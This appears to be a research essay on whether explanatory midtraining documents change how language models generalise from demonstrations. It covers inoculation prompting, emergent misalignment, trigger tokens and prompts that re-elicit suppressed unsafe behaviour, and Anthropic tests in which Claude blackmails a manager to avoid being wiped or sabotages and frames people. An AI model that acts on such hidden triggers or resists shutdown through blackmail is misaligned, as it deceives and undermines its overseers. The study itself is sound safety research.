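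In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this with 17-month-olds, who are too young to extend names reliably by shape. Once a week for seven weeks, eight children played with objects that each had one of four invented names. Objects with the same name matched only in shape. The experimenter then gave an unfamiliar object a new name and asked for another object with that name. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for eight untrained children and 33% by chance. Over eight weeks, the trained children's vocabularies grew by about 41 object names, compared with 14 for the untrained children.

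A second experiment showed that the names mattered. Children who played with the same objects without hearing names chose the matching shape in only 32% of the tests with new objects. The groups were small, but the training had an effect twice. Nobody had told the children that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape.

It is harder to decide what happens when an adult does tell children something. Booth and Waxman (2002), in *Word learning is 'smart'*, gave three-year-olds a new name for an object and described it either as an artefact or as a living thing. The description changed how the children extended the name, which Booth and Waxman took as evidence that children use conceptual knowledge. In *Whose DAM account?*, Smith, Jones and colleagues replied that learned attention could explain the result, because words that suggest life can themselves be cues. ("DAM" stands for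 "dumb attentional mechanism", a phrase from the title of Smith, Jones and Landau's *Naming in young children* (1996).)

The manager's remark can be interpreted in the same two ways. The word "resalable" might make the assistant think about what customers will buy, or it might only draw the assistant's attention to the packaging, because people who talk about resale usually talk about packaging too.

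### How old associations could imitate an explanation

Smith, Colunga and Yoshida discuss an effect called *blocking*. If a learner already knows that a tone predicts a shock, and a light then starts to come on with the tone, they learn little or nothing about the light. The tone already predicts the shock, so there is no prediction error left to learn from.

A formula that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 captures this. After each example, the strength *V* of every cue that was present changes by

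$$\Delta V=\eta\,(\lambda-\textstyle\sum V),$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is the outcome and ∑*V* is the combined strength of the cues present.

Suppose approval counts as 1, and the assistant approves any return whose features have strengths that add up to more than 0.5. Earlier talk about resale has given the seal a strength of 0.4. The manager's approved return has all three features, so repeated approvals like it raise the three strengths equally until they total 1. The refused return has none of the features, so it doesn't change their strengths.

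| What the assistant has learned | Unopened | Under £50 | Within 30 days | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier association only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | refuse everything |
| Demonstrations only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | approve if at least two features hold |
| Earlier association, then demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | approve exactly when unopened |

Neither the earlier association nor the demonstrations would lead the assistant to the resale rule on its own, but together they do. The assistant has only added up some numbers, though an experimenter who saw this result might conclude that the assistant had used the purpose to interpret the demonstrations.

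The order of learning also matters. If the demonstrations come first, price and date each reach 0.33, and later talk about seals does not reduce them. The assistant would then approve an opened item that was cheap and prompt, while the assistant in the last row of the table would refuse it. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian learner, so if explanations work better when they come first, that would favour the associative view.

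### Two versions for language models

On one associative account of midtraining, the documents make a value or a character more likely in general. A model that has read thousands of articles about shops that turn away opened goods may refuse opened returns whether or not any demonstrations follow. There is some sign of this in ship dispatching, where Baines and colleagues found that documents about a charter moderately increased one model's adherence to it before any reinforcement learning on the task.

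The other account is *conditionalisation*. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call a behaviour conditionalised on a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger when the pattern is present than under varied prompts without it. For example, if the same sentence appeared in every training prompt, the model might learn "do this when that sentence is present" instead of a general rule.

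Researchers have studied this view using *inoculation prompting*, a technique for training on demonstrations that have an unwanted trait. Developers add an instruction that asks for the trait to each training prompt, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. A natural interpretation is that the instruction explains the trait away as something the model did because it was asked. But if the model is only linking behaviour to a familiar sentence, removing that sentence should also weaken the traits the developers wanted to keep.

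In one test, Riché and Warncke trained a model on playful replies in French, with an instruction that asked only for playfulness. When later prompted without the instruction, the model mostly lost both traits. When training used thousands of wordings of the instruction, the tendency to reply in French mostly returned, and playfulness increased slightly. Irrelevant sentences in the training prompts also suppressed some traits, although those sentences could not have explained the traits.

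The pattern varied across Riché and Warncke's seven setups. When the traits were Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant sentences made both carry over better to new kinds of request. Each result came from a single training run. They conclude that conditionalisation accounts for part of the effect, and that when inoculation prompting works well, it mainly acts on the unwanted trait as intended.

Other studies show that the suppressed behaviour remains available. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved normally under ordinary prompts but acted maliciously when told it was evil. A prompt stating that it wrote *secure* code also brought back some of the bad behaviour. This last result is hard to explain if the model understood why it was asked to misbehave, but easy to explain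 if any mention of writing code was a partial cue.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace such failures to ambiguous training data. If every example has the same instruction, the data don't show which traits should depend on it. The refund problem has the same ambiguity, and here the prompt is one more feature that fits all the demonstrations.

### What the view predicts

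The associative view predicts that midtraining documents affect behaviour even if no demonstrations follow, but the proof and Bayesian views also allow for this. The associative view differs in predicting that the quality of the reason hardly matters. Documents saying that the shop refunds unopened goods because sealed boxes bring luck should work about as well as documents that give resale as the reason, provided they link seals to refunds as often.

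The view also predicts that behaviour will depend on superficial cues. A model that learned from documents about "unopened" goods might do worse when a customer writes that the factory tape is intact. The cues need not be words, however. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produced just before the model replied. The suppressed behaviour returned more strongly the closer this activity was to that seen during training, and this closeness predicted the return better than similarity of wording or of meaning as measured from the text. A model could therefore respond to a cue that no reader would notice, or treat two very different sentences as the same. These results come from two behaviours in one family of models.

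The third prediction is that when the reason and the usual cue disagree, an assistant who relies on the association will follow the cue. Suppose a customer returns a sealed advent calendar on 27 December. The purpose favours refusal, since nobody will buy the calendar now, but the seal favours approval, so this assistant would approve the refund.

| Test | Prediction if association is enough | Prediction if the learner uses the reason |
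|---|---|---|
| The documents give a bad reason for the same behaviour | about the same effect | a weaker effect, or none |
| The new case uses unfamiliar wording | the effect weakens | the effect remains if the learner understands the wording |
| The reason and the usual cue disagree | the cue decides | the reason decides |

A correct answer about the calendar would still be weak evidence of reasoning, because the model's training data probably includes text about unsold Christmas stock. A fairer test would use invented goods. One set of documents could describe a shop that refunds whatever it can resell, and an unrelated set could describe a gadget that becomes illegal to sell after a given date. No document would connect the gadget with refunds.

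### Whether a network can contain an explanation

One reply is that this account describes the mechanism that produces explanations but doesn't replace them. A brain is also a network of simple units, and people can still explain why shops give refunds.

Rogers and McClelland rejected the suggestion that their network implements a theory. They argue that a scientific theory is explicit, and that people who use one can show the steps from premises to conclusion. The knowledge in their network is spread across its weights and has no such steps. But they also say that few supporters of the theory view would claim that everyday knowledge has these properties, so their objection seems to apply mainly to a version of the view that hardly anyone holds.

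Smith, Colunga and Yoshida see less of a conflict. We can say that someone ate a cookie because they were hungry, or because their level of the hormone leptin was low and another hormone, ghrelin, was released. The second explanation might be wrong, but it does not conflict with the first. They suggest that "concept" may be a summary of what attention and other processes do, just as "hunger" is a summary of what hormones do.

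Smith points out in her commentary that more simulations cannot settle the dispute. One side says that general processes explain how people use categories, and the other says that people need those processes plus something special. The second view can explain anything the first can, because it includes the same processes. Whenever someone simulates a supposedly special ability with general processes, defenders of the second view can look for another special ability.

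A more specific, testable question is whether the system has an internal state that stands for "this can be resold", which many facts can change and on which many decisions depend. Suppose someone tells the assistant that the shop has bought a machine that reseals boxes perfectly. If such a state controls refunds, the assistant should start approving refunds for opened items. It should also price those items as new and put them back on the shelf, even if no demonstration covered pricing or shelving. If refusal is tied directly to the word "opened", the assistant should keep refusing until new demonstrations change that.

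With a language model, researchers can also look for the state itself. They would have to find activity in the model that tracks whether an item can be resold, change it, and check whether the refund decision changes as the explanation implies. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports only a correlation and recommends stronger causal tests. Showing that the activity affects the decision would not be enough, because activity that tracks only whether the item was opened could affect it too. The state would also have to respond to the resealing machine.

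Asking a learner for its reasons is a poor way to find out which rule it extracted. Rogers and McClelland treat giving an explanation as another learned response, and they cite Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people's explanations of their own behaviour often have little to do with what influenced it. A learner might also apply the purpose of refunds correctly without being able to state it.

Even a clear success with the resealing machine would not refute Rogers and McClelland, because they allow for a kind of thinking in which a network feeds its own output back in as the next question. For example, it can complete "John's father is" and then use the answer to find that man's father. In the same way, it could go from "resealed" to "as good as new", then to "can be sold", then to "refund". Each step would be an association, but the system would be using the explanation in every sense that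 matters for predicting its next decision.

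## Whether an explanation changes how a model reads its examples

Suppose a model learns from documents about resale, then sees the manager's refund demonstrations, and afterwards refuses the opened £12 item. The documents may have changed which rule it learned from the demonstrations, which is *binding*. Or they may have taught it to refuse opened goods regardless of the demonstrations, which is *spillover*. A developer who explains demonstrations in advance to control what they teach needs binding. Spillover can be useful, but the documents are then another way of training the behaviour directly.

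Most experiments compare a model that had the documents with one that didn't, after both have seen the demonstrations. That comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Four models instead of two

The test needs four copies of one model. One copy gets the documents and then the demonstrations, one gets only the documents, one gets only the demonstrations, and one gets neither. All four then answer the same discriminating cases. If *T* is the share of answers that follow the rule the documents support, the *interaction term* is

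$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is the effect of the documents on models given the demonstrations, minus their effect on models not given them. Here are two invented results for the refund case, where *T* is the share of opened, cheap, late items that the model refuses to refund.

| | Without documents | With documents | Effect of documents |
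|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Demonstrations, spillover only | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Demonstrations, spillover and binding | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

The term is 70 − 40 − 60 + 30 = 0 in the spillover-only case and 90 − 40 − 60 + 30 = 20 points with binding. An experimenter who looked only at the models with demonstrations would see a large effect of the documents in both cases.

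The interaction term's weakness is that it depends on the scale. Suppose a model's refusal rate is 10% with neither documents nor demonstrations, 30% with documents alone, 40% with demonstrations alone and 72% with both. The interaction is 12 percentage points, yet the documents multiply the odds of refusal by about 3.9 whether or not the model has seen demonstrations. On the Bayesian view, an explanation has this effect when it shifts only the prior. Rates close to 0% or 100% can also hide an interaction, since they leave little room for change. The evidence is much firmer when the same demonstrations move a model *towards* the rule if it has had the documents and *away* from it if it hasn't, because no change of scale can remove that pattern.

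Even then, a positive interaction term would not show that the model had reasoned from a purpose, because the assistant who only added up the strengths of seal, price and date would also produce one.

### Choosing a crew

The largest experiment of this kind is the ship-dispatch study by Baines and colleagues. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews, and two rules a clerk might use. Under the *charter*, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the run, has completed fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. The qualified crew with the fewest runs that year gets the run, and three further tie-breaks follow. Under the *profit* rule, the crew that quotes the lowest total price gets the run. Price is not part of the charter, so the experimenters could make the rules agree or disagree by changing only the quotes.

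One of their demonstrations shows how this works. A run needs three sailors for five days and has a difficulty of 4. Of the five crews that bid, only Kest has a skill of at least 4, so the charter selects Kest. Kest charges a fee of 40 coins to set out, 20 coins per sailor per day and a supplement of 65:

$$40 + (20 \times 3 \times 5) + 65 = 405.$$

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510, so the profit rule also selects Kest. If Kest's first fee were 400 instead of 40, its total would be 765. The charter would still select Kest, but the profit rule would select Uvara, so the case would be discriminating instead of ambiguous. Kest would cost 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew, which is about the average ratio in the study's test cases.

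The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, text about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. All the copies then received the same general instruction-following training and trained on the same 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, in which the reply gave only the name of the chosen crew, with no reason.

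On discriminating cases, the model with charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. The model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Identical demonstrations had left two copies of the same model following opposite rules. (A small share of contrary demonstrations was enough to undo much of this.)

### What the models did before the demonstrations

Those two figures don't establish binding, since both come from models that had documents and demonstrations. A model might already have preferred the charter after reading the documents, and learned from the demonstrations only how to write down its choice. The study's full results, below, include the missing rates. Each row covers 3,000 decisions on discriminating cases.

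| Documents | Demonstrations | Charter's crew | Cheapest crew | Another crew | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | none | 33% | 14% | 26% | 26% |
| Unrelated | none | 16% | 7% | 20% | 57% |
| Profit | none | 19% | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| Charter | ambiguous | 90% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Unrelated | ambiguous | 37% | 55% | 7% | 2% |
| Profit | ambiguous | 5% | 92% | 2% | 1% |

The interaction is 90 − 37 − 33 + 16 = 36 points for the charter documents and 92 − 55 − 30 + 7 = 14 points for the profit documents. Part of each figure reflects the models learning the answer format, because more than half of the answers from the model with unrelated documents were unreadable before the demonstrations.

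One way to avoid this problem is to count only the answers that picked one of the two competing crews. After the same demonstrations, the charter's share of those answers rose from 70% to 93% in the model with charter documents and fell from 70% to 40% in the model with unrelated documents. A change of scale can't remove this difference in direction, which is the study's best evidence for binding.

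The results for the profit documents look different. By the same count, the cheapest crew's share rose from 61% to 95% with the documents and from 30% to 60% without them. The interaction is only 4 points, so most of the effect seems to be spillover. Measured in odds, however, the advantage from the documents grew from about 3.6-fold to about 12-fold, so the size of the interaction depends heavily on the scale used.

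Results were similar in two smaller models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion and 12 billion parameters. With charter documents, the demonstrations raised the charter's share from 69% to 79% in the larger model and left it at 69% in the smaller one. With unrelated documents, its share fell from 67% to 48% in the larger model and from 70% to 24% in the smaller one. The profit documents gave an interaction of about 3 points in the larger model and −20 in the smaller one. In the version with 4 billion parameters, none of the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations.

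These calculations exclude many unreadable answers from before the demonstrations, and the readable ones may not be typical of the rest. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Still, the results for all three larger models suggest that charter documents changed what the models learned from the demonstrations, and that profit documents mostly did not.

A likely reason is that the models needed no help to find the profit rule. Without relevant documents, all of them drifted towards the cheapest crew, although the researchers had tried to set the prices so that such a model would choose about evenly. The charter is much harder to discover from a list of assignments, because a learner has to work out the qualifications and then the order of the tie-breaks. The documents supplied that rule. If this is right, they helped by giving the models a rule they would not otherwise have considered,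 and the reasons given for it, such as making decisions easy to audit, may have contributed nothing.

Another result from Baines and colleagues fits that reading. In some demonstrations, they added phrases that credited the charter for the choice, but these had no strong effect. Such phrases ought to help if models connect demonstrations with an explanation, and the 12-billion-parameter model they used had room to improve, since it followed the charter only 65% of the time.

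### Why a model might like cream cheese

Baines and colleagues did calculate interaction terms in another experiment, an approximate reproduction of work by Li and colleagues. The demonstrations showed a preference for cream cheese. One set of documents connected that preference with affordability, and another connected it with America. The experiment tested whether a model that learned to favour cream cheese would come to favour affordable things, or American ones, more generally.

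They used six open models and ran the full four-way comparison on each. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Interaction, affordability | Interaction, America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 [−0.083, 0.003] | 0.160 [0.110, 0.210] |
| Gemma | 0.115 [0.069, 0.162] | 0.043 [0.004, 0.081] |
| OLMo | −0.008 [−0.056, 0.039] | 0.092 [0.049, 0.136] |
| Qwen | −0.025 [−0.068, 0.018] | 0.020 [−0.029, 0.069] |
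| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199 [0.139, 0.260] | 0.010 [−0.032, 0.052] |
| Granite | 0.084 [0.039, 0.129] | 0.062 [0.019, 0.106] |

Six of the twelve terms are clearly positive, one is marginal and five are not significant. The researchers conclude that the evidence is strong for spillover but weak for binding. In three of the models, for example, the documents about America produced more pro-American answers without the cream-cheese demonstrations than with them.

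That seems to understate binding slightly. If there were no binding and the intervals were right, chance would put an average of about 0.3 terms out of twelve clearly above zero. But the effect is small, about 0.06 on average, and nobody could have predicted where it would appear. Llama had the largest term for America and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the reverse. Each model had one training run per condition, so some of this variation may be due to chance that the intervals don't account for.

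A positive interaction term can also mean that the documents limited an unwanted shift, rather than producing the one a developer hoped for. OLMo's interaction for America is 0.092, although it is one of the three models whose pro-American answers became less common after the demonstrations. The demonstrations must therefore have reduced such answers even more in the copy without documents. The documents made the decline smaller, but they did not lead OLMo to treat cream cheese as a sign of patriotism. The charter documents had a similar effect on the smallest Gemma model that responded to them, stopping the demonstrations from pulling it towards the cheapest crew.

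The researchers lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their results may differ from the original ones for reasons unrelated to binding.

### When the examples come with a reason

Spillover is easier to rule out if models hardly ever show the behaviour before they see the demonstrations. Both cells without demonstrations are then close to zero, so the interaction is just the difference between the two cells with demonstrations.

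Models trained to write code with hidden security flaws can also become hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Inoculation Prompting*, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect disappeared when the requests in the training data gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code. The code was still insecure, but the benign reason changed what the model learned from it about how to behave elsewhere.

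The follow-up experiments in *Inoculation Prompting* complicate this result. Models trained with the educational reason wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it, so the reason had limited only the broader misalignment. But when researchers started a conversation by telling such a model that they were teaching a cybersecurity class, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model did not do this when told the same thing. If the trained model had learned from the reason that the code was harmless, repeating the reason should not have brought back the misaligned answers. Apparently, the model had still learned some of the broader misalignment and associated it with the mention of teaching.

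This is a form of inoculation prompting, although the usual instruction openly asks for the unwanted trait. In the clearest demonstration, which used harmless traits, researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on maths answers written in all-caps Spanish. In every training prompt, they instructed one copy to speak Spanish and another to use capitals. They then removed these instructions and asked only for concise answers. The one-sentence instruction had determined which trait each copy carried into new conversations. The copy instructed to speak Spanish replied in all-caps English 75% of the time, and the copy instructed to use capitals replied in normally capitalised Spanish 96% of the time.

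The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising. If a model already expects Spanish because the prompt asks for it, the Spanish in the reply produces little error, so training does little to change the model's general behavior. This resembles blocking, where the tone already predicts the shock.

The content of the explanation also matters, up to a point. When models were trained on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a prompt with almost the same wording that left out the errors did not. In another test, the researchers trained a model on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls, a procedure that can transmit the preference even though the numbers never mention it. An instruction to love owls blocked the transmission, and so did an instruction to *hate* owls, but an instruction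 to love birds did not. Since an instruction to hate owls doesn't explain a fondness for them, the word "owls" seems to have mattered more in this case than what the instruction meant.

### Alice speaks German

In all these experiments, the model sees the reason alongside the examples. A prior explanation comes earlier, so it can affect how the model reads the examples only if the model remembers it. *Inoculation Prompting* includes a small experiment that tests this, using a fact instead of an explanation.

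The researchers trained a model to reply in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned copies of it on German replies and checked which language each copy used when told "You are Bob".

| Earlier training on Alice and Bob | Prompt during the German fine-tuning | Bob's language afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| yes | "You are a helpful assistant" | German |
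| yes | "You always speak German" | Spanish |
| yes | "You are Alice" | Spanish |
| no | "You are Alice" | German |

The models in the last two rows were fine-tuned on the same data. The words "You are Alice" limited the German to Alice only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. The first row shows that the earlier training did not simply make Bob's Spanish hard to change.

A second version of the experiment partly addresses the possibility that the model had simply learned to make language depend on whichever name appears in the prompt. In this version, Alice was associated with capitals and Bob with Spanish, and the new examples had both traits. Each name reduced the learning of its own trait, which a general habit of attending to names would not explain. Bob's name reduced learning about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but Alice's reduced it much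 less than an instruction to use capitals, and the researchers call the effect inconsistent.

This is a clear case of binding, because something the model learned earlier changed what it learned from later demonstrations. It also supports the associative view, since the model had no explanation for why Alice speaks German.

### A token for unsafe behaviour

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried the same idea on a much larger scale and also gave the model a reason for behaving unsafely. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and used midtraining documents to give it a meaning. The documents described AI systems that behave well except in a special training mode, marked by the token, where they behave unsafely so that researchers can study the behaviour.

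The model was a 120-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The researchers trained it on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with as much ordinary pretraining text, and then trained it as a general assistant. Next, they trained it on 18,447 demonstrations of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, each with a prompt that contained the new token. If the documents worked as intended, the model would treat the bad advice as part of the special mode. Finally, the researchers tested the model without the token.

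The main comparison model was fine-tuned on the same prompts but had none of the documents. It gave risky advice in 49% of tests, compared with 21% for the model with documents. On broader tests for traits such as deception and power seeking, the rates were 41% and 17%. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the model with documents had rates of 0% and 2%. The documents therefore had almost nothing to suppress before the demonstrations, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the documents and demonstrations interact.

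The effect was also selective, suppressing the bad advice more than the style it was written in. In some versions of the data, the advice was in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English, and these styles carried over to ordinary conversations much more than the bad advice did. When the researchers put the token back into the prompt, misalignment rose sharply, while the styles became only slightly more common. The model had still learned the unsafe behaviour, but mostly limited it to prompts containing the token.

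### What baking has to do with it

O'Brien and colleagues then asked whether the meaning of the documents mattered. They wrote three other sets about the same token:

- In *Parity*, AI systems behave equally well inside and outside the mode.
- In *Baking*, systems in the mode relate every question to baking.
- In *Golden Gate*, they relate every question to the Golden Gate Bridge.

None of these gives a model grounds for treating bad medical advice as part of the mode. If a model used the explanation, they should have failed, and they partly did. Compared with no intervention, the documents about unsafe behaviour reduced risky advice by 31.5 percentage points on average, while the three harmless sets reduced it by 9.3. On the broader tests, however, the figures were 20.3 and 13.3 points, so documents with the wrong explanation or none gave about two-thirds of the benefit there.

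The researchers suggest that such documents might teach a model that any behaviour can depend on context. Conditionalisation is another possible explanation, since the token appeared in every fine-tuning prompt and in none of the ordinary test prompts. But it can't fully explain the result, because the comparison model had the same prompts and did not benefit from them.

The meaning of the documents mattered more when reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice replaced the demonstrations. In every run, a model given documents on several kinds of unsafe behaviour had a misbehaviour rate close to zero when tested without the token. With the harmless document sets, the misbehaviour often spread to prompts without the token.

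It isn't clear how far to trust any single figure here. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and in a 550-billion-parameter one the harmless documents did about as well as the unsafe ones. More documents did not always help. Risky advice was least common, at 26%, with 300 million tokens, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that the many examples of bad behaviour in the larger set began to outweigh the statement that such behaviour belonged to a special mode. A model retrained with a fresh set of 300 million tokens was far less protected under reinforcement learning than the first had been.

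### Prompts that resemble the token

A model that had understood the explanation would misbehave only in the special mode. The researchers tested this with ordinary prompts that did not contain the token but told the model it was in some other "mode".

| Prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
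| "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Using the word "quarantine" removed the protection against risky advice. The documents had never used that word in its ordinary sense, so the model may have inferred from their descriptions that the token meant something similar. That would be a kind of understanding, but not one a developer wants. The shared word "mode" may account for some of the rise, and a prompt about "cheerful mode" would help show how much.

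The result was clearer when, after reinforcement learning, the researchers told three trained copies that they were *not* in the special mode. One gave misaligned answers on both tests, one still gave risky advice but did better on the broader questions, and one improved on both, though none behaved entirely well. The presence of the token affected the copies more than the sentence around it did, as the associative view predicts when a cue and a reason disagree.

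Inoculation prompting, which places a sentence next to the examples, did at least as well in most comparisons as prior training on hundreds of millions of tokens of explanatory documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same risky advice, with prompts that openly asked for harmful advice in 64 different wordings. It gave less risky advice than any of the models trained on documents, did about equally well on the broader tests and kept the harmless writing styles slightly better. The documents had an advantage in one setting, reinforcement learning on risky advice alone, where the best set of documents gave more consistent results from run to run. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

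Inoculation prompting can also leave misalignment in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined it along with two other remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, and training on good behaviour afterwards. All three could appear to succeed on standard tests, yet the model was still as broadly misaligned as an untreated one when the prompt contained the right trigger. A test of binding that uses only one style of prompt may therefore miss a lesson the model has learned.

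### What would settle the question

For ship dispatching, the most useful addition would be a better version of the models without demonstrations. Researchers could fine-tune these models on runs in which only one crew bids. These runs would teach the answer format without showing how to choose, so the unreadable answers would disappear and the four rates would be comparable.

A better design would give every model the same documents, so that spillover would cancel out. Suppose the documents describe a trade in which shop assistants who care about resale stamp their decisions in blue ink, and those who care about the cost of inspecting cheap returns use green. The documents treat both groups alike. Half of the models then get the manager's ambiguous decisions with blue stamps, and the other half get the same decisions with green stamps. Finally, all the models decide what to do about opened,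 cheap, late items, on a form with no stamp.

If the documents change what models learn from the demonstrations, the blue models should refuse more of these items than the green models. Spillover can't produce that difference, because both groups trained on the same documents. The ink alone shouldn't produce it either, and the researchers could check this by training another pair of models without the documents and by swapping the colours in half of the experiments.

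The number of training runs would matter more than the number of test questions. Without binding, either model in a pair would be equally likely to refuse more items, so six separately midtrained pairs would all differ in the predicted direction only 1 time in 64. Seeing all six do so would be better evidence than thousands of answers from one pair.

A model that merely linked blue ink with resale could also pass this test. Telling the blue models about the resealing machine would help show whether they had used the reason.

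## Whether reasons teach more than examples or bare descriptions

A shop manager with an hour left to train an assistant could demonstrate more decisions, state the rule ("approve unopened items") or give the reason for it ("we have to resell what comes back"). Once the assistant knows the rule, the reason adds nothing for the eight kinds of request in the refund table. It matters in cases like the sealed advent calendar returned after Christmas. The rule supports a refund, but the shop would struggle to resell the calendar, which is a reason to refuse.

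A fair test of whether reasons teach more therefore needs cases that neither the examples nor the stated rule settles. The training texts must also differ only in whether they include reasons, which is harder to arrange.

### Training a model not to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful shortcuts when it acts on its own. In one of their tests, Claude handles email at a fictional company and learns that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude could try to save itself by threatening to reveal the affair. In two other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

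The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 replies to similar scenarios, all of which turned down the shortcut. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to be transparent or to respect established norms, and deleted the instruction before training. These replies also turned down the shortcut, but they were more likely to discuss the model's values and ethics. The best set cut the rate to about 3%. A smaller comparison with 8,000 conversations in every set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

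In a third kind of data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer for an electricity grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up their decisions. Three million tokens of such advice brought the rate down to about 1%. It took about 85 million tokens of the reasoned refusals to get the same result.

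Claude never faces a temptation of its own in the advice data, so a model that learned only what to do in familiar situations should not have benefited much. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is often not enough, and that a model must learn why it makes sense.

### What else differed between the replies

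The two sets of refusals differed in more than their reasons, because the better replies also demonstrated extra good conduct. The most effective instruction told Claude to oppose deception, admit uncertainty, object openly to unjust rules and still let humans decide. In a sample reply produced with this instruction, Claude plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The plainer replies also contained some reasons. In a sample produced without the instruction, Claude rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity, though it spends more time weighing the model's goals.

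The advice data have a similar problem. Claude drafted each reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then a new copy of Claude rewrote the draft with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model took harmful shortcuts 19% of the time instead of 1%. But advice about a dilemma usually gives reasons even without rewriting. If the drafts did too, the mere presence of reasons can't explain most of the gap. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better recommendations or both.

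The general quality of the replies doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing refusals with the model that Anthropic used to score replies during reinforcement learning, and these refusals worked even worse than the first set. They think the model's scores were a poor guide in these situations.

The researchers could make the missing comparison fairly simply by taking the replies behind the 3% result, deleting the discussion of values, keeping the decision and whatever Claude does next, and training on what remains. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily do this, because the company was testing its own method on models whose weights it doesn't release. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully explain their results and that the results may depend on details of Anthropic's training.

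Kutasov and colleagues also compared several kinds of midtraining document. Some stated what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others reported how Claude tends to behave. The most effective kinds either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in an essay about their country's constitution. The researchers suspect that models learn more from discussion than from prescription. They also attribute some of the effect to the variety of formats, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

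Outside Anthropic, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model to show compassion for animals, using either documents or questions with compassionate answers. The model scored 77% on their test after the documents and 40% after the answers, but this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The documents repeatedly described institutions that considered animal welfare and got good results. They avoided ethical arguments and never told the reader to care about animals, so they were closer to teaching an association than to giving a moral reason. However, the model trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers, so the amount of text could explain the difference in scores.

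In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had each base model write a document about every request. The documents focused on what might happen if the model answered, and also covered the user's goal, the relevant facts and the best way to respond. They then trained the model on these documents together with reasoned answers. Attempts to get harmful help from their largest model succeeded 4.9% of the time, down from 25.4% before this training. Because this compares the model only with its earlier self, it doesn't show how much the discussion of consequences contributed beyond the safe answers.

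### Two clauses nobody demonstrated

The charter in the ship-dispatch experiments has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a run. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the midtraining documents but used only five in the demonstrations. One of the two unused clauses disqualifies a crew that has already completed three runs that week. The other breaks certain ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter. These two clauses are *held-out rules*, which no demonstration broke or depended on.

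In this experiment, every demonstration followed the charter where it conflicted with profit. Models then followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. GLM-4.5-Air complied in 53% of cases that depended on a held-out clause with the documents, and in 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The models had learned something from description that they had not learned from the demonstrations, but even GLM-4.5-Air got nearly half of these cases wrong.

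The models had probably learned the clauses despite the problem. After copies of GLM-4.5-Air had trained on charter documents and then on other demonstrations, the researchers asked them how they would choose a crew. A sample answer lists all seven criteria, including the two held-out ones.

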